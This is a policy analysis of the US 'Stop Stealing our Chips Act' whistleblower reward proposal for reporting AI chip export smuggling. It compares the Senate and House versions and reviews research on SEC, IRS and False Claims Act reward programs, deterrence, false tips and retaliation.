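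Companies can't claim a reward, so TechInsights, which found TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei processor, would not have been eligible. An analyst there might have qualified, but only by reporting to the Commerce Department before TSMC did. IAPS suggested that the people who discovered the violation could have earned $300 million. A Sophgo engineer who had reported the orders a year earlier would have had a much stronger claim.

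### What counts as original information

To earn an award, a whistleblower would have to supply *original information*, which has to meet four conditions:

- It comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis.
- The Commerce Department does not already know it from another source.
- It does not come entirely from news reports, court hearings or government documents, unless the person was the source for them.
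- The person offers it voluntarily, before any official asks.

The word "analysis" means that outsiders could qualify too. A researcher who combined Malaysian import records with company filings and worked out that a supposed data center did not exist could qualify, even if every document was public. The researcher would have to add analysis of their own, so forwarding a newspaper article would not be enough.

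The second condition could disqualify employees who report a problem internally first, as most companies ask them to. Suppose Maya tells her employer's legal department. The company investigates and reports itself to the Bureau in the hope of a smaller fine. When Maya files her own report a week later, the Bureau already has the information from another source, so she loses her claim. The SEC avoids this by paying employees whose internal complaint led the company to report itself.

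The House companion bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would partly fix this by counting information the department already has if the whistleblower was its original source. Without such a rule, an employee who wants the reward has reason to report to the government before telling the company, which companies fear reward programs will encourage.

### Compliance staff

The people most likely to spot a false customer are often those whose job is to check customers, but the bill would generally deny them an award for what they learn through that work. The reasoning, which also comes from the SEC program, is that a company needs to be able to investigate itself without its investigators collecting awards for what they find.

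The exclusion covers information that someone obtained as:

- an officer, director, trustee or partner of an entity that handles internal reports of violations
- an employee of an entity that conducts compliance work or internal audits for the violator
- an employee of an accounting firm, in some cases

The second item is poorly worded. It clearly covers an outside firm that a server maker hires to audit its customers. It presumably also covers the server maker's own compliance staff, but "an employee of an entity that conducts compliance" is an odd way to describe them. The SEC's rule is clearer because it separately names employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit.

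Compliance staff could still earn an award if they reasonably believe that going to the government is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They could also earn one if at least 120 days have passed since they took the information to their supervisor, the audit committee, or the head of the legal or compliance department.

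The financial-harm exception suits securities fraud, where investors lose money. A company that smuggles usually makes money until it gets caught, and Congress is worried about military harm. A compliance officer could argue that a large fine would be a financial harm, but adding national security to the exception would be simpler.

The obstruction exception suits chip smuggling better. Prosecutors allege that someone prepared dummy servers for inspectors, and a compliance officer at Supermicro who had learned of the preparations would very likely have qualified for the exception.

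The exception gives the company 120 days to act, but chips can move much faster, as Supermicro's servers allegedly did in the spring of 2025. A compliance officer could report sooner, but might lose the award by doing so. Waiting is also risky, because the company could confess first, and the officer's information would then no longer be original.

The exceptions apply to every disqualification, including the rule against information obtained through crime. Read literally, they could let someone who stole documents become eligible by showing them to a supervisor and waiting 120 days. IAPS pointed this out before the Senate vote and suggested limiting the exceptions to compliance and audit staff, but the wording stayed in the bill.

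### Reporting, anonymity and the 60-day decision

The Commerce Department would have 120 days from the bill's enactment to set up the program and a secure website for reports. People could report planned or completed shipments. They could do so anonymously, with or without a lawyer, although the department could require their name before paying an award.

The Senate added a condition that whistleblowers must make their reports under penalty of perjury to receive an award. This should discourage fabricated reports, but it is hard to reconcile with anonymity, since an oath normally requires a name. The SEC solves this by having an anonymous whistleblower sign the declaration and leave it with a lawyer, who files the report. The Commerce Department could copy this approach in its own rules.

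Within 60 days of receiving a report, the department would have to decide whether it was credible, though the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline. If the department found the report credible, it would have to open a formal investigation. The bill sets no minimum size, so the department would have to investigate a credible report about one graphics card as well as one about a warehouse full of servers, even though the agency has too few analysts.

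The version of the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) that Rounds and Warner introduced would have required the department to finish each investigation within 180 days unless the case was "particularly complex". Nearly every serious chip case would have needed that exception. Applied Materials, for example, settled more than three years after its last illegal shipment. The version that passed calls only for "urgency" and a reasonable length of time.

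Whistleblowers would get an update within 90 days of reporting and at least every 90 days after that. The bill's first version required one every 30 days. The department could leave out anything that might compromise a case, including whether an investigation exists, so an update could contain almost nothing. This precaution is sensible because the person asking might work for the smugglers, but it will frustrate honest whistleblowers. Anyone who repeatedly filed reports that were not credible could lose the right to file more.

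### How large an award would be

An award would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine the government collects. To set the amount within that range, the Secretary of Commerce would consider how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

For a collected fine of $1 billion, the calculation is:

- minimum award: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million
- maximum award: 30% × $1 billion = $300 million

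The size of an award depends on how much of the penalty is collected. The Bureau sometimes suspends part of a penalty, as it did with half of Cadence's $95 million. If Cadence never had to pay that half, an award would have been $4.75 million to $14.25 million, instead of $9.5 million to $28.5 million. If the fined company were a shell with no money, the whistleblower would get nothing, however large the fine.

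Under the Senate bill, people who report together would split an award equally, even if one of them brought the documents and the others only confirmed the story. The bill has no clear rule for people who report the same scheme separately, so the 30 percent maximum might apply to each award or to all of them combined. The House bill sets a single maximum for the whole case and lets the Secretary divide the money.

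#### Whether the Bureau has to pay

Under the Senate bill, the Secretary "may" pay an award. The 10 percent minimum applies only if the Secretary decides to pay, so a whistleblower could receive nothing. The House bill uses "shall", as the SEC's law does. FinCEN's program began with a similar weakness. The 2020 law that created it set a 30 percent maximum but no minimum, and Congress added a 10 percent minimum in 2022.

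There is a case for leaving the Secretary some discretion, because neither bill specifically bars awards to people who helped run the smuggling, and the word "may" would let the department turn them down. But it would also let a future secretary refuse a $200 million award because it looked embarrassing. It would be better to require payment and explicitly exclude the smugglers. Neither bill gives a whistleblower an explicit right to appeal, whereas someone the SEC turns down can appeal to a federal appeals court.

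#### The $1 million threshold

The House bill rewards only information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The Senate bill has no threshold and had none when Rounds and Warner introduced it, so IAPS's description of the bill as having a $1 million threshold is true only of the House version. A $500,000 fine, like the one GlobalFoundries paid, could therefore lead to an award of $50,000 to $150,000 under the Senate bill but no award under the House bill.

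A threshold would spare the Bureau from calculating awards for minor cases, but a tipster often can't tell at the start whether a case will exceed $1 million. For example, a warehouse worker who sees one truck may not know it is part of a $300 million scheme.

#### Forfeitures and criminal fines

The Senate bill's stated purpose includes rewards for information that leads to fines or to the forfeiture of property, but its rules on awards cover only fines. A tip that led agents to $50 million worth of smuggled chips, but to no fine, would apparently earn nothing. The first version left out forfeitures, so the Senate seems to have added them to the purpose without changing the award rules to match. The House bill has a similar flaw. It counts forfeitures that bring money into the reward fund, but its list of deposits to the fund includes only fines.

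This omission is serious in smuggling cases because the chips can be the most valuable thing the government gets from a reseller or front company.

It is less clear whether criminal fines count toward an award. A criminal fine under ECRA seems to count, because ECRA uses the word "fine" for both the Bureau's civil penalties and the criminal penalties that courts impose. Fines for related crimes under other statutes, such as conspiracy or smuggling, do not count.

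But the money from criminal fines would probably never reach the reward fund. It normally goes to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services to victims. One clause of the Senate bill exempts fines owed to the new reward fund, but another bars the reward fund from receiving money owed to the Crime Victims Fund. Each clause depends on the other, so they don't settle where the money goes.

A third provision probably does. The reward fund receives only fines from cases that the Commerce Secretary brings, and only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. IAPS read the earlier text the same way. The Bureau might then have to pay an award based on a criminal fine out of civil fines from other cases. The sums would usually be small, because for large shipments ECRA's criminal fines are much lower than its civil penalties.

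### Protection against retaliation

An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower for reporting a violation or helping an investigation. A worker who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court for reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The time limit would be six years from the retaliation or three years from when the worker learned the important facts, and never more than ten years. People who knowingly file false reports would get no protection.

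The Senate bill may not protect employees who complain only to their boss. It lists "reporting violations to the employer" among the protected acts, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. The SEC's whistleblower law has the same mismatch. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's law did not protect an executive who had complained to senior managers but not to the SEC. If courts read the Senate bill the same way, Maya's employer could fire her the day after she told her manager, and she would have no claim under the bill.

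The House bill would fix this by protecting people who report internally, even if they never contact the government. It would also forbid employers to stop anyone from talking to the Commerce Department, a ban that should cover confidentiality agreements. The Senate bill contains neither provision.

The Senate bill does not expressly apply its anti-retaliation rights to jobs abroad, although Whistleblower.law, a law firm's site, says it would give them to certain foreign whistleblowers. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a claim under the SEC's whistleblower law from a Taiwanese compliance officer who said Siemens had retaliated against him over his reports about its business in China. The court found that Congress had not extended the law's protection to other countries. A clerk in Johor could therefore be eligible for a $20 million award but have no protection in an American court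 if her employer fired her.

Secrecy may matter more to the whistleblower. The bill would bar the department from revealing information likely to identify her and exempt that information from freedom-of-information requests. A defendant could still learn her name if a public case required it. The department could also share the information with other agencies and foreign police, with whatever assurances of confidentiality the Secretary considered appropriate. A source who suspected that the local police had ties to the smugglers would want to know that before reporting.

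### The fund that would pay for it

Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund at the Treasury. When a whistleblower's information started a case or was essential to it, the fine would go into the fund. The money would pay for awards and for running the program, including investigations of whistleblower reports. If no awards were outstanding, the Bureau could spend the rest on any export enforcement. Any money left at the end of the fiscal year would go to the Treasury's general account.

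If a single large case led to a $1 billion fine and a $300 million whistleblower award, the Bureau would have $700 million left, about three times its funding for 2026. It could spend that money without asking Congress, but only until the fiscal year ended on September 30. The Bureau could hardly hire and train permanent agents with money that might no longer be available in a few months. IAPS wanted to limit the fund to awards and the program's own costs, but the Senate kept the wider use.

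The year-end transfer in the first version could have emptied the fund before the Bureau paid whistleblowers. A fine that arrived in August might have gone to the Treasury in October while officials were still deciding on the award. The version that passed keeps the estimated amount of outstanding awards in the fund. The House bill would keep at least $100 million, adjusted for inflation, or enough to cover pending awards, whichever is more.

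The fund would start empty, and under every version of the bill it would receive only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower. The $252 million from Applied Materials, for example, would have added nothing unless a whistleblower had been behind the case. IAPS expected the Bureau's existing penalties to build up the fund within a year or two, but if the first whistleblower cases take three or four years, the fund would stay empty for that long.

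Until then, the Bureau would have to use its ordinary budget to pay for the website, the publicity and the people who read the reports. Warner's office presented the lack of new funding as an advantage. It may be one for taxpayers, but in the first years every analyst assigned to the program would be taken off other work.

### How the versions compare

Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, sponsors the House bill. In June 2026 he proposed a slightly revised text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It allows 180 days to set up the program instead of 120, and lets the Secretary consider additional factors when setting an award. The table uses the revised text for the House bill.

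| | Senate, as introduced | Senate, as passed | House, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine for an award | None | None | More than $1 million |
| Payment of awards | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Share of the collected fine | 10% to 30% | 10% to 30% | 10% to 30% |
| Cases brought by other agencies | Not covered | Not covered | Covered at the Secretary's discretion |
| Violations before the law takes effect | No rule | No rule | Covered, if the report comes afterwards |
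| Time limit for investigations | 180 days, unless complex | A reasonable time | A reasonable time |
| Status updates | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | After 60 days, then every 180 |
| Reports under penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
| Employees who report only to their employer | Protection doubtful | Protection doubtful | Protected |
| Money kept in the fund at year's end | None | Enough for outstanding awards | $100 million or pending awards, whichever is greater |

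The House text is better for most potential whistleblowers. It would require the Bureau to pay, protect people who go to their boss first, and make clear that reports about past smuggling count. The Senate text is better for people with information about small cases, but its looser wording would make it easier for the Bureau to refuse people it didn't want to reward.

### Supporters and objections

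According to IAPS, analysts at the Center for a New American Security and at American Compass, a conservative think tank, have recommended a whistleblower program like the one in the bill, as has the US-China Commission, which advises Congress. The bill's sponsors argued that violations too often go unreported, and cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each made deals worth more than $100 million. Whistleblower.law also supports the bill, but the firm behind it represents whistleblowers and would gain clients if the bill passed.

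Organized opposition is hard to find. Most of the objections are ones that businesses raised against earlier programs: that rewards attract false or exaggerated tips, draw employees away from internal channels, and make compliance more expensive. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, says its members already let staff report chip diversion anonymously, but it has not named those members.

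The perjury rule and the power to ban repeat offenders should deal with many of the false tips, but someone still has to read them first. The concern about internal channels is stronger. IAPS replies that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally, but the SEC rewards people for doing so and protects their claim to a reward if the company then reports itself. The Senate bill lacks that protection, so the SEC's figure may be a poor guide to what chip-company employees would do.

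Some also worry that rewards would lead people to stage violations and report them. IAPS considers this highly unlikely, because the award comes out of a fine that the violator has paid. A person who set up a fake smuggling company and reported it would get back at most 30 percent of the fine.

A more realistic danger is that employees will wait to report. An employee who reports a $10 million shipment could earn at most $6 million, which is 30 percent of a $20 million fine. If she waits until the company has shipped $100 million worth, the maximum rises to $60 million, and ten times as many chips are in China. The Secretary could reduce her award because timeliness is one of the factors, but even 10 percent of the larger fine would be $20 million. Her main reason to hurry is that a colleague might report first and leave her with nothing, a risk that grows with the number of people in the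 scheme.

### Where the bill stands

Kean introduced the House bill on November 28, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted an amendment and approved the bill by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists several related bills it approved the same day, two of them by 44 votes to 0. One of those two would raise ECRA's civil penalties, which could make awards larger. The other would give the government ten years to bring export cases, so fewer tips would arrive too late.

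On May 20, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming offered the final text, the US Senate's *SA 5445* (2026), on Rounds's behalf to replace the entire original bill. The Senate passed the amended bill the same day, and it was still pending in the House in June.

Kean's June text was an attempt to attach the House version to the annual defense authorization bill, to which lawmakers often attach other legislation because it passes nearly every year. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, and negotiators from both chambers published a final text on December 8, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

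The whistleblower bill does not appear to be one of the chip measures in that text. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of the press coverage, names three: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Together they cover sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, smuggling, and exports of chipmaking equipment. The campaign had focused mainly on the same three for months. A Senate amendment was expected to include them in July, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported that American Compass and two other conservative groups had urged House leaders to include them despite White House opposition.

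This is good evidence but not proof, because reporters could have overlooked a less controversial provision. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one called "Other Matters", and covers subjects as different as submarines and forests.

If the defense bill does not include the whistleblower program, the quickest way to enact it is for the House to pass the Senate's text unchanged. Any change, such as replacing "may" with "shall", would require another Senate vote. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again.

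## What studies of reward programs have found

Supporters of rewards often cite the sums that the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have collected with whistleblowers' help, but those totals don't show what the agencies would have collected without offering rewards. A few studies have tried to find out, mostly in health-care fraud, accounting fraud and tax.

### The SEC and IRS totals

The SEC's awards have varied widely from year to year. Awards must be 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, so the last column gives the range of collections that each total implies.

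| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total awarded | Implied collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $2 billion to $6 billion |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $850 million to $2.55 billion |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $200 million to $600 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $527 million to $1.58 billion |

The 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), and the 2023 and 2024 award totals come from Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments*. One $279 million award made up nearly half of the 2023 total. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier with awards but still strongly supports the program.

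Awards often come years after the case, so comparing a year's awards with the same year's penalties would be a mistake. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 across all its cases, with or without whistleblowers. That total includes $235 million that the SEC counted as already satisfied in a separate court case, and it covers money ordered, which may not have been paid yet.

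Tip counts need even more careful interpretation. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the year before. Without theirs, tips rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000 in a year when award money fell by three-quarters. Orrick (2026) reports a larger figure for 2025, a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, but it includes reports from outside the whistleblower program.

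The IRS has run its current whistleblower reward program since 2007. By July 2026, it had recovered more than $8 billion with whistleblowers' information and paid them more than $1.4 billion, according to the IRS. In fiscal 2024, it paid whistleblowers $123.5 million, or 26 percent of the $474.7 million it collected with their information, according to the IRS's *Whistleblower Office Annual Report 2024*. The number of awards fell from 121 to 105 that year, while their total value rose by 39 percent, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*.

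The IRS office also opened 14,926 new award claims in fiscal 2024, 13 percent more than its average for the previous four years, according to the IRS. The 105 awards mostly came from much older claims, so dividing them by the number of new claims doesn't give a success rate, though most claims clearly earn nothing.

Three awards from the SEC's 2025 report show why such totals are hard to interpret. One whistleblower received about $2 million for information that led staff to open an investigation. A group shared about $12 million for helping to widen an investigation and its charges. A third person explained complicated transactions in a case that was already under way, and received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money. The government might never have found the first case without a tip. It was already investigating the other two, so only part of any money collected in them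 can be credited to the whistleblowers' help, and nobody has worked out how much.

Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblowers' impact on health care fraud examined by Annals of Internal Medicine* summarizes a 2008 article on 379 health care fraud cases, which recovered $9.3 billion and paid whistleblowers more than $1 billion. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers worked for the companies they reported. This is good evidence that insiders play a large part in these cases, but it doesn't show how many of them would have come forward without a reward.

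### Whether rewards bring more and better information

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. All the cases had led to shareholder lawsuits. Employees were the most common source, at 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, according to *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (Whistleblower Network News, 2010).

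Dyck, Morse and Zingales then compared industries where the False Claims Act offered employees a reward, chiefly in health care, with those where it did not. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in the first group and 14 percent in the second. Supporters of rewards often cite this gap.

The gap is striking, but it rests on very few cases. The overall share could be 17 percent only if about a ninth of the frauds were in industries with rewards. That is at most about 24 cases, of which employees exposed about ten. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Nurses and billing clerks see the false claims themselves, and many have professional duties to patients. The sample also includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show whether rewards helped reveal frauds that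 would otherwise have stayed hidden.

#### Penalties in cases with whistleblowers

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied whether whistleblowers make a difference once the government brings a case. They obtained employees' allegations from the government and matched them with enforcement actions over false financial reports. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the data covered 1,133 companies between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which had at least one whistleblower.

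One study found that cases with a whistleblower ended in higher fines for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and that regulators started proceedings sooner. In an earlier version of the study, penalties were 30 percent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long, according to Compliance Week's *Study*. The extra penalties totaled more than $16 billion, according to JD Supra's summary of the earlier version. That averages about $110 million per case, which suggests that a few very large cases account for much of the total.

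Call and colleagues controlled for the number and type of violations, but they could not control for everything that makes a fraud serious. An employee is more likely to risk a career to report a blatant fraud that has ruined people than a doubtful accounting choice, and courts would punish the blatant fraud more heavily even without a whistleblower. Some of the difference in penalties may therefore reflect which frauds whistleblowers report.

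The study also provides little evidence about rewards themselves, because nearly all of the period it covers came before the SEC started paying large ones. It does support the view that inside information is valuable to investigators. Testing whether people who come forward for money bring equally good information would require a setting in which the rewards changed.

#### Larger rewards under the False Claims Act

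Dey and colleagues found such a setting. They studied 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012, more than half of them over health spending. The law paid rewards throughout the country for the whole period, but three court rulings made suits more lucrative in some regions than in others:

- In 1994 an appeals court in the West limited the Justice Department's power to block a settlement between a whistleblower and a company.
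- In 2002 an appeals court in the Midwest let whistleblowers recover more than they had first claimed.
- In 2007 a ruling in Illinois allowed penalties far larger than the government's losses.

Counting suits before and after a ruling would be misleading if suits were becoming more common everywhere. The study therefore uses *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in places that the ruling did not affect:

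Effect = (change in affected courts) − (change in other courts).

Suppose suits rise from 100 to 117 a year in the affected courts and from 100 to 110 in the others. The estimated effect is 17 − 10, or 7 extra suits a year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the ruling. Dey and colleagues found no significant difference between those earlier trends.

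After the rulings, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts. The Justice Department investigated the average suit 36.5 percent longer. The share of suits the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims, both shares should have fallen.

The increase in suits is the most convincing result, because the number filed in other courts did not fall. Whistleblowers can often choose where to sue, so a fall would have suggested that some had moved their suits to the more generous courts.

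The evidence that the suits were better is weaker, because the rulings could have changed how cases ended without changing the quality of the tips. After the 1994 ruling, the Justice Department could no longer veto a settlement in a suit it had not joined. That made it easier for the two sides to settle and gave the department a reason to join more suits to keep control of them. Dey and colleagues mention both effects as reasons the ruling helped whistleblowers. Longer investigations are also ambiguous, because either better information or larger sums at stake could have justified the extra work.

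The sample also leaves out about 2,500 suits from the period that were still sealed. The citation for the Illinois ruling is to a trial court's decision, which doesn't bind other courts as the study's design requires.

Even if its findings are correct, the study measures the effect of increasing an existing reward. Introducing a first reward could have a much greater effect, since whistleblowers were previously paid nothing and lawyers would start looking for clients. The effect could also be smaller if few people hear about the reward.

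Its data do show that informants need not be senior. Rank-and-file staff filed about 59 percent of the suits brought by employees, and middle managers filed 27 percent. A quarter of the rank-and-file suits ended in a settlement, compared with 28 percent for middle managers and 33 percent for executives.

#### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see every violation and every decision not to report one, even those that would stay hidden outside the lab. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, volunteers played members of three-person firms or members of the public. The manager of a firm could break the law, which earned money for everyone in the firm and cost the public money. The employees then decided whether to report the manager. Every report led to a fine for the manager. The employee who reported lost money in some versions of the experiment and gained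 money in others.

In some versions of the experiment, the members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The researchers wanted to know whether payment would reduce the moral satisfaction of reporting by making a whistleblower look greedy, an effect economists call *crowding out*. According to the abstract of the paper by Butler and colleagues, rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out the wish for approval.

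Most of the earlier experiments they review also found that rewards increase reporting. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that even modest rewards made participants more likely to report a player they had seen enrich himself at others' expense.

However, an experiment in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* found that offering a reward led to less reporting than offering none in some situations. Because the result is limited to those situations, it doesn't refute the other studies, but it does mean that a badly designed program could reduce reporting. The worst design might be a reward that people think they are unlikely to get, since it leads them to treat reporting as a financial decision while making the expected payoff look small.

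These volunteers risked a few dollars, not a career or a work visa, and none had to testify against a friend. The experiments show that money and conscience can work together, but they can't be used to estimate how large a reward a real employee would need.

### Whether rewards deter violations

A reward could deter crimes even if nobody ever claims it. If a scheme needs six people and any of them could earn millions by exposing it, the organizer has to trust all six or pay them enough to stay quiet, so some schemes will no longer be worth the risk. No agency's totals include this deterrent effect, which might be a larger benefit than catching more people.

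In an experiment that Butler and colleagues review, Bigoni and colleagues (2012) had volunteers play companies that could secretly agree to fix prices. Paying the first company to report an agreement led to frequent reporting and strongly deterred such agreements. But in a similar experiment in which the game was played only once, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) found that rewards increased reporting without lowering prices.

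Abbink and Wu (2017) found that amnesty and rewards for whistleblowers strongly deterred bribes between people who dealt with each other once, but were much less effective when the same pair dealt with each other repeatedly. A partner who expects years of profitable business has more to lose by reporting.

Reporting also has to lead to punishment. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which misconduct spread quickly among participants when a reporting system was missing or unused. When the researchers made punishment severe and certain, participants were willing to report and misconduct fell substantially. The experiment concerned reporting inside an organization, but a public agency that leaves good tips unread would give people the same reason not to report.

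#### Accounting fraud after the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act's whistleblower rewards applied to every listed company at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) used companies whose shares were held by the pension funds of states with their own false claims laws. An employee of one of these companies might already earn a reward under state law by exposing fraud against the pension fund, so Dodd-Frank should have affected these companies less than the rest.

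Berger and Lee used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups, and estimated that the act reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. The comparison removes the effect of changes that affected all companies equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. This is probably the strongest study of deterrence by a national reward program.

The study's main weakness is that pension funds don't choose shares at random. The companies they invest in may be larger and more closely watched, and may have responded differently to the law's many other provisions. Researchers also have to infer fraud from cases that came to light or from warning signs in the accounts. If dishonest managers responded to the new rewards by telling fewer people, some of the apparent fall in fraud could be due to better concealment.

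Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu (2017) studied a milder problem, aggressive accounting. They measured it using *abnormal accruals*, the part of reported profit that neither cash flows nor ordinary business explains, which tends to be larger when managers want to flatter their results. They found less aggressive reporting after Dodd-Frank, which fits with Berger and Lee's result. But a company can have abnormal accruals for honest reasons, such as a large order that the customer hasn't paid for yet, and a manager who stops inflating accruals can flatter the results in other ways, such as by delaying maintenance.

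Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies became more cautious in their accounting and taxes after an employee made an allegation against them. This is evidence that whistleblowing deters misconduct, but most of those employees had not been offered rewards.

#### Medicare fraud

Jetson Leder-Luis estimated how much whistleblowers' suits over four types of fraud saved Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, by deterring further fraud. He combined records of whistleblowers' suits from 1987 to 2018 with Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016. The savings were about ten times the settlements, according to Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*.

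Medicare is unusually well suited to studying deterrence because every hospital bills it for each treatment. Researchers can see whether hospitals that were never sued also stop using a dubious charge after another hospital is caught, and can measure that effect separately from the money the defendant pays back.

The tenfold figure comes from four large, successful cases, each involving a type of billing that could be tracked through the claims data, so it should not be applied to other suits. Most suits fail, and a failed suit probably deters nobody. The study also measures the effect of suits rather than of rewards, so it is evidence for rewards only if the whistleblowers would not have sued without a reward. That is a fairly safe assumption for False Claims Act suits, because litigation takes years and lawyers usually take the cases for a share of the award.

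#### Tax collection in Israel

Eli Amir, Adi Lazar and Shai Levi (2018) studied a whistleblowing program that the Israeli tax authority launched with a media campaign. Tax collections rose afterwards, particularly in industries with a high risk of evasion. Deterrence should produce this pattern, since honest businesses have no reason to change what they pay.

The program and the publicity campaign started together. A plumber who hears on the radio that the tax authority is looking for evaders may start declaring cash payments because he fears an audit, even if he doesn't expect any customer to report him. The study therefore supports a publicized whistleblower program but doesn't show how much of the effect came from the publicity. This matters less in practice, because a reward can't deter people who haven't heard of it.

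### False and weak tips

Weak claims are common. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, so about 85 percent of those who received a final decision got nothing. It also barred five people from the program for repeatedly filing frivolous claims. The SEC says such claims drain resources and slow the review of better ones.

Those denials were of requests for money, and they don't show that the tips were false. An accurate tip can earn no award because the staff never used it or already had the information. The two people who sent 12,000 tips are closer to what critics have in mind. Software can fairly easily set aside thousands of similar messages from one sender, but an investigator might spend a month on a single plausible lie about a competitor.

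Fewer than 30 percent of the False Claims Act suits that Dey and colleagues studied ended in a settlement. They take this as a sign that most suits lacked merit or strong enough evidence. The Justice Department joins only about a quarter of all suits filed under the act. These failure rates are high, given that people who sue need a lawyer, have to file a formal complaint and get nothing if they lose. An agency that lets people submit tips for free through a website should expect more weak ones.

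Hotlines that pay no rewards also receive plenty of weak claims, so a high failure rate doesn't prove that rewards cause them. A better test is to compare the extra claims that a larger reward brings in with the ones people would have filed anyway. On that comparison, the False Claims Act study found no decline in quality. The study can't show whether the agency used its time well. If each case takes a third longer to investigate, an agency with the same number of staff has to leave other work undone.

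### Reporting inside the company first

In *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), the Institute for Legal Reform shares the worry that employees will bypass internal reporting to get a reward. It proposes limiting whistleblowers to 10 percent of the recovery if they sue without first using the company's reporting system. It also objects to letting whistleblowers continue a suit after the company has disclosed the same facts to the government.

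Dey and colleagues tested the main claim and found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before suing. This is the best evidence available, but the data cover only people who eventually sued. They leave out employees who told a manager and saw the problem fixed, so they would not show a fall in the number of such employees.

The same court records suggest why people don't stop at an internal complaint. According to the whistleblowers, most companies ignored the problem, 10 percent tried to cover it up, and only 6 percent opened an investigation. These are one side's allegations, and companies that dealt with complaints properly are less likely to be sued. But in the cases that reached court, whistleblowers had usually tried reporting internally or would have achieved little by doing so.

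The Institute for Legal Reform also thinks that awards are too large. It wants to cap them at $15 million, and calculates that a cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. That implies that awards in those cases totaled at least $824 million. No study reviewed here tests a cap of that size. Some of those whistleblowers would surely have come forward for $15 million, but the institute assumes that all of them would have. If even one executive stayed silent because $15 million was too little, the government could lose more than the cap saved.

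### Retaliation

Most whistleblowers in these studies suffered for coming forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had details for only 17 employees, 82 percent of whom were fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. They concluded that employees were generally worse off for having reported.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. Whistleblowers said their employers had fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in 16 percent, threatened them in 10 percent and demoted them in 6 percent. Only 21 percent reported no retaliation.

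The researchers then used public records to track as many as 1,168 whistleblowers, and compared each with a colleague of the same sex and similar age in a similar job at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower ($5,500 to $6,500), even ten years later. They were not noticeably more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or get into legal trouble. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for about 21 years.

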